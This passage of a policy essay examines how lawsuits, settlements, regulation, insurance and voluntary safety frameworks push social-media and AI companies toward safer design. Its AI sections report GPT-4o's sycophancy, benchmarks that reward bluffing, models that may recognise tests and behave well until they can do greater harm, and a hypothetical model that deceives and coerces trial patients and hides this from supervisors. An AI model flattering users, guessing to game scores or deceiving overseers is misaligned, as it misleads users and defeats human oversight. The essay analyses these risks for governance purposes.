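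The case for changing the feed is less clear. Meta must offer a chronological feed as an alternative, but this type of feed showed people more material from untrustworthy sources in the 2020 experiment. Meta has had to provide one in Europe for years, and the Knight-Georgetown Institute says there is no measurable evidence that it made young users more satisfied or healthier. In *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, Jackson (2026) quotes Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat of New York University calling the optional feed a major missed opportunity. Rosenblat suggests letting people choose the subjects and accounts they want to see. A court could order Meta to use such a feed, but nobody yet knows how well it would protect teenagers.

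Meta expected to record an expense of about $10 billion for the deal. That is large by the standards of product liability, but it is about three months of Meta's profit. A board would notice an expense of that size, but it may not outweigh ten years of income from a more engaging product. This could be why Meta gave up some hours of teenage use and kept its feed ranking.

### The clause about rivals

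Meta guaranteed about 70% of the money and will pay the remaining $5 billion or so only if competitors accept similar duties and make matching payments. Those competitors are YouTube and TikTok according to Meta's announcement, but Bansal and Hendrix, citing the settlement itself, also include Snap. If the competitors accept, Meta's daily limit for teenagers will fall to one hour and the night block will run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, the usage limits last five years, or up to ten if the competitors agree to the stricter limits.

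Meta says it needs competitors to join because teenagers who reach the limit on one app will open another. A research letter in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* supports this. Hale and two colleagues applied the settlement's rules to records of how teenagers in a large US study had used their phones. As Spangler reports, Meta's apps accounted for only 19.7% of the time these teenagers spent on the five biggest platforms:

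| | Rules on Meta's apps only | Rules on all five platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Teenagers who would ever reach the two-hour limit | 7.7% | 63.1% |
| Use prevented on days over the limit | 58 minutes | 120 minutes |
| Use prevented on nights when the block applied | 10 minutes | 37 minutes |

Hale calls these figures an outer limit. They assume that no parent lifts the restrictions and that no teenager gets around them. The figures for Meta alone count only time lost on Meta's apps, and some of that time would move to TikTok.

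A company that restricts its own product loses users to competitors that don't, even if all of them would accept the restriction as a common rule. The boiler code solved that problem because a state could impose it on every manufacturer. Meta is paying state officials to obtain a common rule, and *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions* (Keller, 2026) found no precedent for a company offering such a bounty. The newsletter Platformer accuses Meta of presenting a prisoner's dilemma with its rivals as moral leadership. Both criticisms may be fair, but the data suggest that a rule for Meta alone would do little for most teenagers.

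TikTok has since made its own deal, agreeing in September to pay Alabama $116.2 million, and another $183.8 million if enough other states settle with it. Keller finds TikTok's product commitments weak compared with Meta's, even where the wording is identical. If other states accept similar terms, they may collect TikTok's money without triggering Meta's stricter limits, which take effect only if its rivals accept substantively equivalent duties. YouTube and Snap had announced no comparable deal with the states by late November.

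### Settled cases and a $25 billion penalty

Lawsuits by individuals and school districts continued after the settlement with the states. A second Los Angeles trial began in late October, on claims by two teenagers who said they started using YouTube as early as age 3 and the other apps at about 9. Both had already settled with TikTok and YouTube. Meta settled with one just before the trial and with the other during or soon after jury selection, as Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial* (2026) reports. Snap, the last remaining defendant, settled with both on 2 November, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026). The first school district chosen for trial had also settled with every company.

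The March verdict in Los Angeles is still the only one a jury has reached in an individual's case, and it is under appeal. Private settlements compensate the plaintiffs, but they keep internal documents out of open court and give other designers no ruling on which features are unreasonably dangerous. If higher courts decide that Section 230 or the First Amendment protects infinite scroll after all, much of the pressure on the companies could disappear.

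The largest penalty of the year was for misleading statements. In October a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion after a jury found that it had misled Facebook users about the privacy of their data and how it handled hate speech (PBS News' *Meta must pay New Mexico $25 billion, its biggest fine ever* (2026)). Meta will appeal. The penalty exceeds everything Meta has agreed to pay over harm to teenagers. A company can avoid such penalties by making its product match its promises or by promising less, so they may make companies more careful about what they say without making their products safer.

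### Free-speech objections

Regulating feeds raises a First Amendment question that car safety rules did not, because a feed consists almost entirely of speech. In 2024 the Supreme Court said that a platform is expressing itself when it selects posts by its own standards, but it left open whether this applies to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour.

Lower courts have allowed some laws about design and blocked others. In 2022 California passed a law copying Britain's children's code, and a federal judge blocked it the following year. In September 2025 a federal appeals court let California enforce most of another law, which restricts personalized feeds for minors, but blocked the part that required platforms to hide like counts by default. Meta has now agreed to hide them as part of a settlement. Keller argues that settlements like this let governments obtain rules that would be unconstitutional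 as laws, through private negotiations that the affected users can't challenge.

Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, considers several of the changes reasonable in themselves, including limits on notifications at night. But to identify teenagers, Meta must estimate everyone's age, which means collecting more data about adults too. Ruane also worries that the duty to keep sexual material away from minors could lead to censorship of posts about gay and transgender people or reproductive health. It is unclear whether any user could sue to stop such censorship.

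The deal's defenders answer that Meta agreed to it. "Private parties can do what they want," Laura Marquez-Garrett, a lawyer for families suing the companies, told Jackson. Meta's consent is a good answer to the complaint that the states forced it to speak or stay silent, although it was facing a trial and far larger claims when it agreed. The defense is less persuasive for a 17-year-old who uses Instagram to organize a protest at midnight and had no part in the negotiations. Haley Hinkle of Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, argues that by asking a court to approve these protections, Meta has conceded that law enforcers can regulate a platform's design. Meta's competitors have not conceded this, and if the states try to impose the same duties on them at trial, a court will have to decide how much of a feed's design counts as speech.

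## AI developers: the pressures they face and what they have changed

Free speech is an even harder question for chatbots than for social media feeds. Other people write the posts in a feed, but a chatbot's answers come from a language model, a program that its developer trained on huge amounts of text. The developer can't easily blame other people for what the chatbot says, though it can argue that the answers are protected speech.

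Chatbots reached a mass market only in late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, so there is little history to judge. According to lawsuits, the people harmed so far are mostly users in distress, some of them teenagers, and a few people whom users attacked. Developers could have prevented some of this harm with methods they already had, such as ending a dangerous conversation or checking a user's age. They know much less about larger dangers such as misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer never intended. Nobody can yet guarantee that a very capable model won't do this.

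### The update that users liked too much

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's statement *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI started withdrawing it four days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trained its model. The model writes answers to a prompt, OpenAI scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. An update in April 2025 added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

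OpenAI did not publish the weights, but invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose somebody asks about a bad business plan:

| Answer | Main score | Chance of a thumbs-up | Total using the main score only | Total with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Training favours flattery over honest answers once thumbs-up ratings make up more than about 43% of the total training signal. Facebook's feed had the same problem when it gave too much weight to comments.

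The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some of the company's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. It trusted the users and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

Unlike car buyers in 1956, who only failed to pay for safety, ChatGPT's users helped to train sycophancy into the product through their ratings, because they could tell at once whether an answer was pleasant but often couldn't tell whether it was good advice. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thinks that using thumbs-up data at all is risky.

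Public embarrassment then worked quickly because the flattery was obvious and OpenAI still had the old version. The company also promised to test for flattery and to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that flattering replies had fallen from 14.5% to under 6% in its own tests. Although users had rejected absurd flattery, some wanted to keep a milder kind. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT at the launch of GPT-5, so many people complained about losing a model they had grown attached to that the company soon brought it back for paying customers. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

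### Do rankings reward accuracy?

Independent rankings could help buyers choose more accurate models, much as crash ratings helped them choose stronger cars. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) that when OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra didn't answer a factual question correctly, it gave a wrong answer 59% of the time and otherwise declined to answer. On the same measure in late October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 gave wrong answers 50% of the time, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 11% and Gemini 4 Argon 4%. Small differences would mean little because the firm ran the models at different effort settings, but these differences are large.

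A model can do well without guessing often, as Carbon did when it ranked first overall in October. But Astra ranked second in November even though it guessed, rather than declining to answer, on most of the questions it didn't get right. General ability evidently raises a model's rank much more than guessing lowers it.

Many tests encourage guessing because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong or missing one. Under this scoring, a model that is 20% sure of an answer gains 0.2 points on average by guessing. If the test deducted a point for a wrong answer, the same guess would lose 0.6 points on average. Adam Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that most tests don't penalize wrong answers more than missing ones, and so reward developers for building models that bluff. Businesses that need accurate answers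 can use the separate figures on guessing, but no documented design change has followed from them.

### Is a chatbot a product?

Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with them. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google, which had since rehired the founders.

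The defendants argued that Character.AI was a service, which would rule out strict liability, and that the First Amendment protected what its characters said. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case proceed. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas in the conversations. Garcia had complained, for example, that the app did not confirm users' ages and gave its characters human mannerisms. The court in *Lemmon v. Snap* made a similar distinction between a speed filter and a user's posts.

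The judge was also not prepared to hold at that stage that the model's output was speech. The defendants had compared it to video games and social media, but had not explained why words strung together by a language model express anything. She accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, so the defendants could have raised the argument again later in the case.

A ruling this early assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, and other courts don't have to follow it. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, warns that such early wins may give plaintiffs false hope, but also that lawsuits could destroy the AI industry. No higher court reviewed the ruling, because the judge refused to allow an early appeal, as National Law Review reports.

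In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle the families' cases (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). ABC 17 News reports that the settlements cover Garcia's case and four others in New York, Colorado and Texas, and that the terms were not immediately available. Calvert (2026), in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, expects litigation to continue for a long time because settlements leave the legal questions open.

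California courts have not yet decided whether ChatGPT is a product. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) describes twelve cases against OpenAI that a San Francisco court began handling together in February. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a software-based service. The plaintiffs say that it reinforced delusions and suicidal thoughts, and that OpenAI released it without enough testing. In August the judge was still appointing the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). No jury appears to have decided a chatbot death case yet. The EU's new Product Liability Directive lists software as a product, so claims under it avoid the dispute over whether software counts as one.

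### What changed after the lawsuits

The best-known case against OpenAI concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued in August, alleging that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but ChatGPT continued the conversation. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had been at risk for years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). Both accounts could be accurate, in which case the main question in the case is whether a chatbot that detects a crisis should do more than recommend a helpline.

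On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. It and Character.AI have made these changes for younger users:

| Date | Change | Pressure shortly before |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Character.AI gives under-18s a separate, more restricted model | Garcia's suit in October and a suit by two Texas families |
| September 2025 | OpenAI introduces parental controls | The Raines' suit in August and a federal inquiry into chatbots and children |
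| November 2025 | Character.AI stops under-18s from having open-ended chats | More suits by families, and the same inquiry |
| January 2026 | ChatGPT begins estimating users' ages and restricting those who seem under 18 | OpenAI had promised this three weeks after the Raines sued |
| August 2026 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger safeguards | Florida's suit in June |

Lawsuits probably contributed to these changes, given the timing, but senators, regulators and newspapers were pressing the companies at the same time, and OpenAI was already working on how ChatGPT handled people in distress. The changes came much faster than the Bonanza's new tail, partly because software is easy to update.

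Some of the changes protect users better than others. Parental controls work only if a parent and teenager link their accounts, and the teenager can unlink them, although ChatGPT then notifies the parent. Age estimation doesn't require parents to do anything, but it protects a teenager only if it estimates their age correctly. Character.AI's ban on under-18s went furthest, but it restricted who could use the product without making the chats themselves safer. The company said under-18s made up less than a tenth of its users, so the ban probably cost it less than a change for everyone would have.

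Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. It had once been worth over $1 billion, but the winning bid for its platform in December was just over $32 million, subject to court approval. That is less than a seventh of the damages against Tesla in the Autopilot case. A company of this size cannot pay more than a few large verdicts, so the families were in a stronger position because they had also sued Google. Character.AI says the service will continue under its new owner, without the accounts and data of under-18s.

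### Victims who never used the chatbot

Some of the people harmed by chatbots did not choose to use them. In one case, a man killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly reinforced his belief that people were plotting against him. Courthouse News reports that both estates are suing OpenAI separately, partly under strict liability for a defective design. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause one lawsuit until the other ended.

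OpenAI also faces a suit over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. A victim's widow says that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack and that the First Amendment doesn't protect the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. These suits may be bystanders' only direct influence on ChatGPT's design, but they are hard to win because a person, not ChatGPT, committed the crime.

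Courts can sometimes act before more harm occurs. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* describes a lawsuit by a woman who said her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan threats against her. OpenAI had suspended the man's account the day before she sued, and the judge ordered that it stay blocked. The order may have protected her, but it applied to only one user and did not change the product.

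Google faces similar claims. Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* describes a March 2026 suit that appears to be the first wrongful-death case over Google's chatbot.

### The states sue

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and it wants to hold the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, adds that courts have rejected attempts to defend chatbots under Section 230.

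On 14 October eight more states sued OpenAI. They filed separately but used the same outside lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found large identical passages in the complaints. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, especially parents, that ChatGPT was safe when it was harmful. They also accuse it of using flattery and imitating human emotion to keep people talking, and of collecting children's data without proper consent.

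These claims closely resemble the ones that led to Meta's settlement in August. But 42 attorneys general joined the 2023 litigation against Meta, while only eight are suing OpenAI, and seven of the eight are Republicans (Newsroom America, *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). A smaller group, mostly from one party, may find it harder to force a national settlement.

The states also want court orders that would change how ChatGPT works. Some of their demands go well beyond chatbots for teenagers. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states want to restrict self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. No accepted test can show this, so such an order might amount to a ban. Iowa has a separate claim about how OpenAI tests agents, AI systems that carry out computer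 tasks on their own.

OpenAI says no system is perfect and it already has age-specific protections that many competitors lack. It wants rules for the whole industry, as Meta did. Private plaintiffs are also still suing. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents many of them, announced three more cases that week, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. It is too soon to credit the October suits with any change to ChatGPT, since the main protections for teenagers came earlier.

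### Insurers back away

Insurers have mostly responded to AI by limiting what they cover. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, produced clauses that exclude generative AI harms from ordinary business liability policies, starting in January 2026. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI risks. AIG said it had no plans at the time to use its exclusion.

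Insurers worry that AI losses could all happen at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, and each has a 1% chance of an AI accident in a year. If the accidents are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year and will almost never see more than 130. But if all 10,000 use the same model and a single fault affects them all, it may see no claims for decades and then 10,000 in a single year. The average is still 100 a year, but the insurer could go bankrupt before it has collected enough premiums to cover the claims.

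Other insurers see a new market. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling cover through Lloyd's of London for losses from chatbots that make more mistakes than expected. It gave the example of a chatbot whose accuracy drops from 95% to 85%. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where Trout works, tests AI agents against a safety standard before it insures them. An insurer that tests the product can learn far more than cyber insurers did from questionnaires. But these policies mostly cover businesses that use models or build agents on top of them.

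The companies that develop the largest AI models can buy only limited insurance. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of insurance for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources thought the amount was lower. It also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had considered setting aside investors' money to pay claims. There is no documented case of an insurer getting one of these developers to change a model.

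### A voluntary framework with an export ban

The US has no general federal licensing law for AI models. In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to set up a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly did not create a licensing requirement.

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An analysis in Lawfare in October called the result a licensing system in practice.

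These actions show that the government can stop a release as abruptly as regulators grounded the 737 MAX. But Boeing returned its plane to service after making specific, publicly documented changes, whereas Anthropic's models returned without any documented design change. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Developers now have a strong reason to satisfy officials, which will make models safer only if those officials focus on the right risks.

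In September, senators of both parties proposed making developers and users of advanced AI civilly and criminally liable for misuse of these systems, including cyberattacks by agents that escape control. The senators argued that this would give companies more reason to prevent attacks, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. The proposal has not become law, so any influence it has had on companies comes from the possibility that it will.

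### State and European rules

Two California laws took effect in January 2026. One requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York has passed a similar law. The other California law requires operators of companion chatbots to have a plan for users who talk about suicide. They must also remind minors at least every three hours that they should take a break and that they are not talking to a person. OpenAI had already added break reminders to ChatGPT in August 2025, two months before the governor signed the chatbot law.

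In December 2025, Trump ordered officials to challenge state AI rules that the administration considers too burdensome. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* (2026) argues that companies would still face lawsuits over design, because the order does not stop courts from applying ordinary liability law.

The EU's AI Act is broader than any American law. Its bans on a few uses, such as scoring people by their social behaviour, began in February 2025. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document their models, and developers of the most powerful ones have also had to assess and reduce serious risks. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

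Rules for high-risk uses, such as choosing job applicants, were due to take effect in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, and negotiators for the European Parliament and member states agreed in May 2026 to move the date to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Companies had complained that the technical standards they needed weren't ready. Because of the delay, it is too early to tell whether this part of the Act improves design. The Act's rules for general-purpose models have led to a lot of paperwork and published risk plans, but there is little public evidence that developers have changed their models because of the rules.

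### Promises that depend on competitors

Developers began writing their own safety rules before most of these laws existed. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with similar frameworks. Each lists dangerous abilities to test for, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the protections the company will add if a model has them.

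These frameworks have changed products. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would significantly help someone with basic scientific training make such a weapon. Following its policy, it tightened security around the model and added classifiers, which are separate programs that check conversations and block dangerous answers. OpenAI added comparable protections to its ChatGPT agent two months later. No regulator had ordered either company to do this.

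Competition has also weakened developers' safety promises. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, and would still keep its protections stronger than the competitor's.

Anthropic had gone further than most developers by promising to stop training more powerful models if it could not make them safe enough. Time magazine reported in February 2026 that the company had dropped this promise. The new policy commits it to delay development only if it is ahead of its competitors and believes the risk of catastrophe is significant. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop, careless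 ones will determine how fast AI advances.

That may be true, but no developer will stop if they all reason this way. Meta made the same argument about time limits for teenagers. Anthropic weakened its limits on itself and promised more openness in return, including regular reports on the risks of its models and outside reviews of some of them.

The industry's main joint body, the Frontier Model Forum, can't enforce a common limit. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about weaknesses, threats and worrying abilities in their models. The agreement could spread warnings between companies, as NASA's reporting system does among pilots. But unlike INPO, the Forum doesn't grade its members or threaten their insurance, and its members compete directly with each other.

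OpenAI and Anthropic briefly tested each other's public models in the summer of 2025. Anthropic found some flattery in nearly every model it tested, including its own. Both companies published their results, unlike INPO, the US nuclear industry's inspection body, but neither could make the other fix anything.

### METR's review of Anthropic

Anthropic's new reports gave outsiders more to check. METR, a non-profit that evaluates the dangers of AI models, reviewed the company's claim that its models, as of July 2026, carried a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. In October, METR said its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and much less because of the company's safeguards or how it had trained the models to behave.

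METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the company's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A model that is safe because it can't do much harm will become more dangerous as its abilities improve, unless its protections improve too. Developers make money by improving those abilities, so commercial pressure will steadily weaken METR's main reason for thinking the risk was low. Anthropic deserves some credit for letting METR see the unpublished examples and criticize it openly. But METR can't keep a model off the market, and Anthropic has given up its own promise to stop.

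## Which historical lessons apply to AI

Most of the lawsuits and laws aimed at AI developers are less than two years old, which is too short a record to show how well outside pressure works. People who propose AI policies therefore draw lessons from older industries, especially nuclear technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that make the nuclear comparison. Some look to early attempts to control the atomic bomb, and others to arms races, treaties or the regulation of power stations.

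Hatz thinks such comparisons can be useful even when the technologies are very different. They can supply concepts, such as deterrence, or make a radical proposal easier to discuss because serious people once considered something like it. They can also show what has failed before. In 1946 the United States proposed putting dangerous nuclear work under international control, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan, seeing it as an attempt to preserve America's lead. A country behind in AI might reject a similar plan for the same reason.

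Historical comparisons can't prove that a policy will work. Researchers can't test whether a fairer plan would have succeeded in 1946, and there has been only one nuclear age to study. Hatz's review also left out works that made no recommendations for AI, so it can't show how often the comparison fails. For the steering column rule, researchers could compare cars with light trucks, which the rule did not cover until 1981. Even good evidence of that kind applies to AI only if AI resembles cars in the respects that made the rule work.

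### When nobody knows the fix

Carmakers in the 1960s already had the collapsible steering column, and boilermakers had the butt joint before the Brockton explosion, so outside pressure only had to make them use these designs. AI developers also already have some fixes, such as age checks and classifiers. But nobody knows how to make a very capable model reliably pursue the aims its developer intended, so there is no known fix for a court or regulator to require.

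The best reply is that incentives can also lead companies to search for safer designs, as they did when makers of CT scanners developed ways to cut radiation. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, applies this to AI in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024). He argues that regulators are good at enforcing established practices but bad at making companies look for new ones. Negligence liability has the same weakness, whereas strict liability keeps a developer financially responsible for whatever risk remains.

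Strict liability could also encourage developers to wait. *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, a summary of Weil's longer article, points out that current negligence law does not treat declining to build or release a model as a reasonable precaution. Under strict liability, a developer with doubts about a model could save money by delaying it or selling a weaker one. Neither option requires a scientific breakthrough, so in this sense a safer design is always available, though at the cost of some revenue.

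Research is harder to encourage because competitors can copy the results. Suppose a $300 million programme would cut the expected liability of each of five developers by $100 million. Together they would save $500 million, but none would pay for it alone. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, accepts that liability doesn't solve this problem and suggests prizes and public subsidies. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes another remedy, making developers pay part of the cost of one another's catastrophes, much as reactor owners do. Each would then gain when a competitor adopted a better safety method.

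*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government top up developers' research contributions under a formula that favours projects with several backers. The formula adds up the square roots of the contributions and squares the sum to set the project's total funding. The government would add $12 million if four developers gave $1 million each, bringing the total to $16 million, but nothing if one developer gave $4 million.

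Money improves the odds of finding a solution but doesn't guarantee one. The Franklin Institute's experiments settled several disputes about why boilers burst, yet hundreds of people died in steamboat explosions over the next two decades. Scanner makers could measure a patient's radiation dose, so they knew whether they had reduced it. Alignment researchers have no agreed measure of success, so a company could spend heavily on work that looks good but does little to make AI safer.

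### Learning without crashes

The US car-safety regulator worked out the value of the collapsible steering column by comparing thousands of deaths, and American regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX only after a second crash. An AI catastrophe might provide only one case. If it killed enough people, or left the survivors unable to correct the system that caused it, nobody would have the chance to redesign anything.

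Industries with few disasters have learned from near misses and from models of how an accident might happen. Trout reviewed how insurers priced cyberattacks, pandemics, nuclear accidents and terrorism. Insurers did fairly well with dangers they had recognized, even when data was scarce, but badly with those they had not imagined. The attacks of 11 September 2001 surprised them, and affordable terrorism cover then disappeared. AI catastrophes have at least been widely discussed. But nuclear insurers could watch similar reactors run for decades, while leading AI models are replaced within months.

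AI developers have one advantage over carmakers, which is that they can copy a model and put it through thousands of simulated emergencies without hurting anyone. But unlike a crash dummy, a model may recognize that it is in a test, and some recent models have said they suspected they were being tested. A model can suspect this and still behave as it would anywhere else, but good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the model may have recognized the test. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* raises the possibility that a model more aware of its situation would behave well until it could do greater harm.

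Regulators have already dealt with a product that behaved differently when tested. Volkswagen programmed about 11 million diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and fully control their exhaust only during those tests. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy in 2014 by measuring exhaust on the road, and European regulators later added road tests. The equivalent for AI is to monitor models in ordinary use.

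Monitoring would catch frequent misbehaviour, but it might find nothing if a model would misbehave only when a rare opportunity arose. Volkswagen's cars, by contrast, polluted on every journey. People inside the company also knew about the cheating software because its engineers had written it on purpose, whereas an AI developer might not know that its model behaves differently when its inputs don't look like a test.

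Some of the danger from AI may also come before a model is released. Kierans and colleagues cite an analysis suggesting that developers may use their most advanced models internally for long periods, partly to build the next ones. An unsold car endangers few people, but a model with broad access to a company's computers could do serious damage during this period, and an evaluation just before release would come too late to prevent it.

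### Charging for a disaster that has not happened

Liability works poorly when the harm exceeds what the company can pay. Trout estimated in 2025 that one company could buy at most about $20 billion of insurance. Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta could each pay that much themselves, but several start-ups probably could not have done so at the time. Trout used to consider developers' limited assets the main problem with their incentives, but now puts more weight on the race for market share.

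That change of mind depends on the loss stopping at $20 billion. A $10 trillion catastrophe would cost about nine times the $1.1 trillion that all US property and casualty insurers together hold as a cushion against losses. No developer could pay that much, and if the legal system had collapsed, no court could force a developer to pay even what it could.

Weil would therefore make developers pay earlier, after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. In his example, an AI model running a drug trial recruits patients through deception and coercion, and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 patients, causing each $100,000 of harm. The jury also finds that using the model carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, or $2 billion in expected harm. Split among the 100 patients, that gives each $20 million in punitive damages on top of compensation.

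This would charge the developer in full only if the drug accident had been certain to happen. Weil's aim, according to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, is for developers to expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause. Let *p* be the chance of the catastrophe, *L* the loss, and *w* the chance of a warning accident that leads to a successful lawsuit. The punitive damages *D* then have to satisfy

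*wD* = *pL*, so *D* = *pL*/*w*.

Suppose a model has a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion loss. The expected harm is $100 million. If the chance of a warning accident is 1 in 100, the damages must be $10 billion. A developer facing a 1% chance of paying $10 billion would spend up to $100 million to remove the risk. The rarer the warning, the larger the award has to be:

| Chance of a warning accident | Punitive damages needed |
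|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $1 billion |
| 1 in 100 | $10 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | $100 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 trillion |

American courts would be unlikely to award $10 billion on this basis. In 2003 the Supreme Court said punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be constitutional. Even at nine times the compensation, a $10 billion award would require a warning accident that did about $1.1 billion of harm. In Weil's drug trial the compensation was only $10 million. The Court did once uphold $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of actual harm, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost its victim millions. But in 2007 it said juries may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the lawsuit, and nearly everyone threatened by a catastrophe would be outside it.

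Punitive damages also normally require malice or recklessness, which would be hard to prove after most AI accidents. Weil acknowledges these obstacles and thinks legislation is a more likely route than court rulings. Legislators could remove the need to prove malice, but they can't repeal a constitutional limit. Civil penalties might give them more room. PBS News reported that a New Mexico judge ordered Meta in October to pay a $25 billion civil penalty for misleading Facebook users. Meta said it would appeal.

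Only some companies could pay. Meta could afford $10 billion, about what it expected its settlement with the states to cost, but that is more than 300 times the winning bid for Character.AI's platform. A developer worth $20 billion could pay the full charge in this example only if the chance of a warning accident was at least 1 in 200.

The award also depends on the probability of catastrophe, which nobody knows. A jury that put it at 1 in 10,000 would award $100 billion, while one that put it at 1 in a million would award $1 billion. Weil replies that every safety policy depends on some estimate of the risk, and that a jury at least has an actual failure to learn from. That is a fair point against critics who would leave the estimate to a regulator. But Trout suspects that a developer facing such unpredictable awards might consider good lawyers a more reliable investment than safety work.

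Developers might also prevent the warning accidents without reducing the larger danger. The company in Weil's example could stop its model from recruiting patients without addressing the model's tendency to deceive people. When commenters raised this problem under Weil's summary, he agreed that it was real. He would award the extra damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective way to prevent the small accident would also have reduced the risk of the large one. Juries would then have to decide how far that was true, which is another difficult question.

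### Compulsory insurance with a cap

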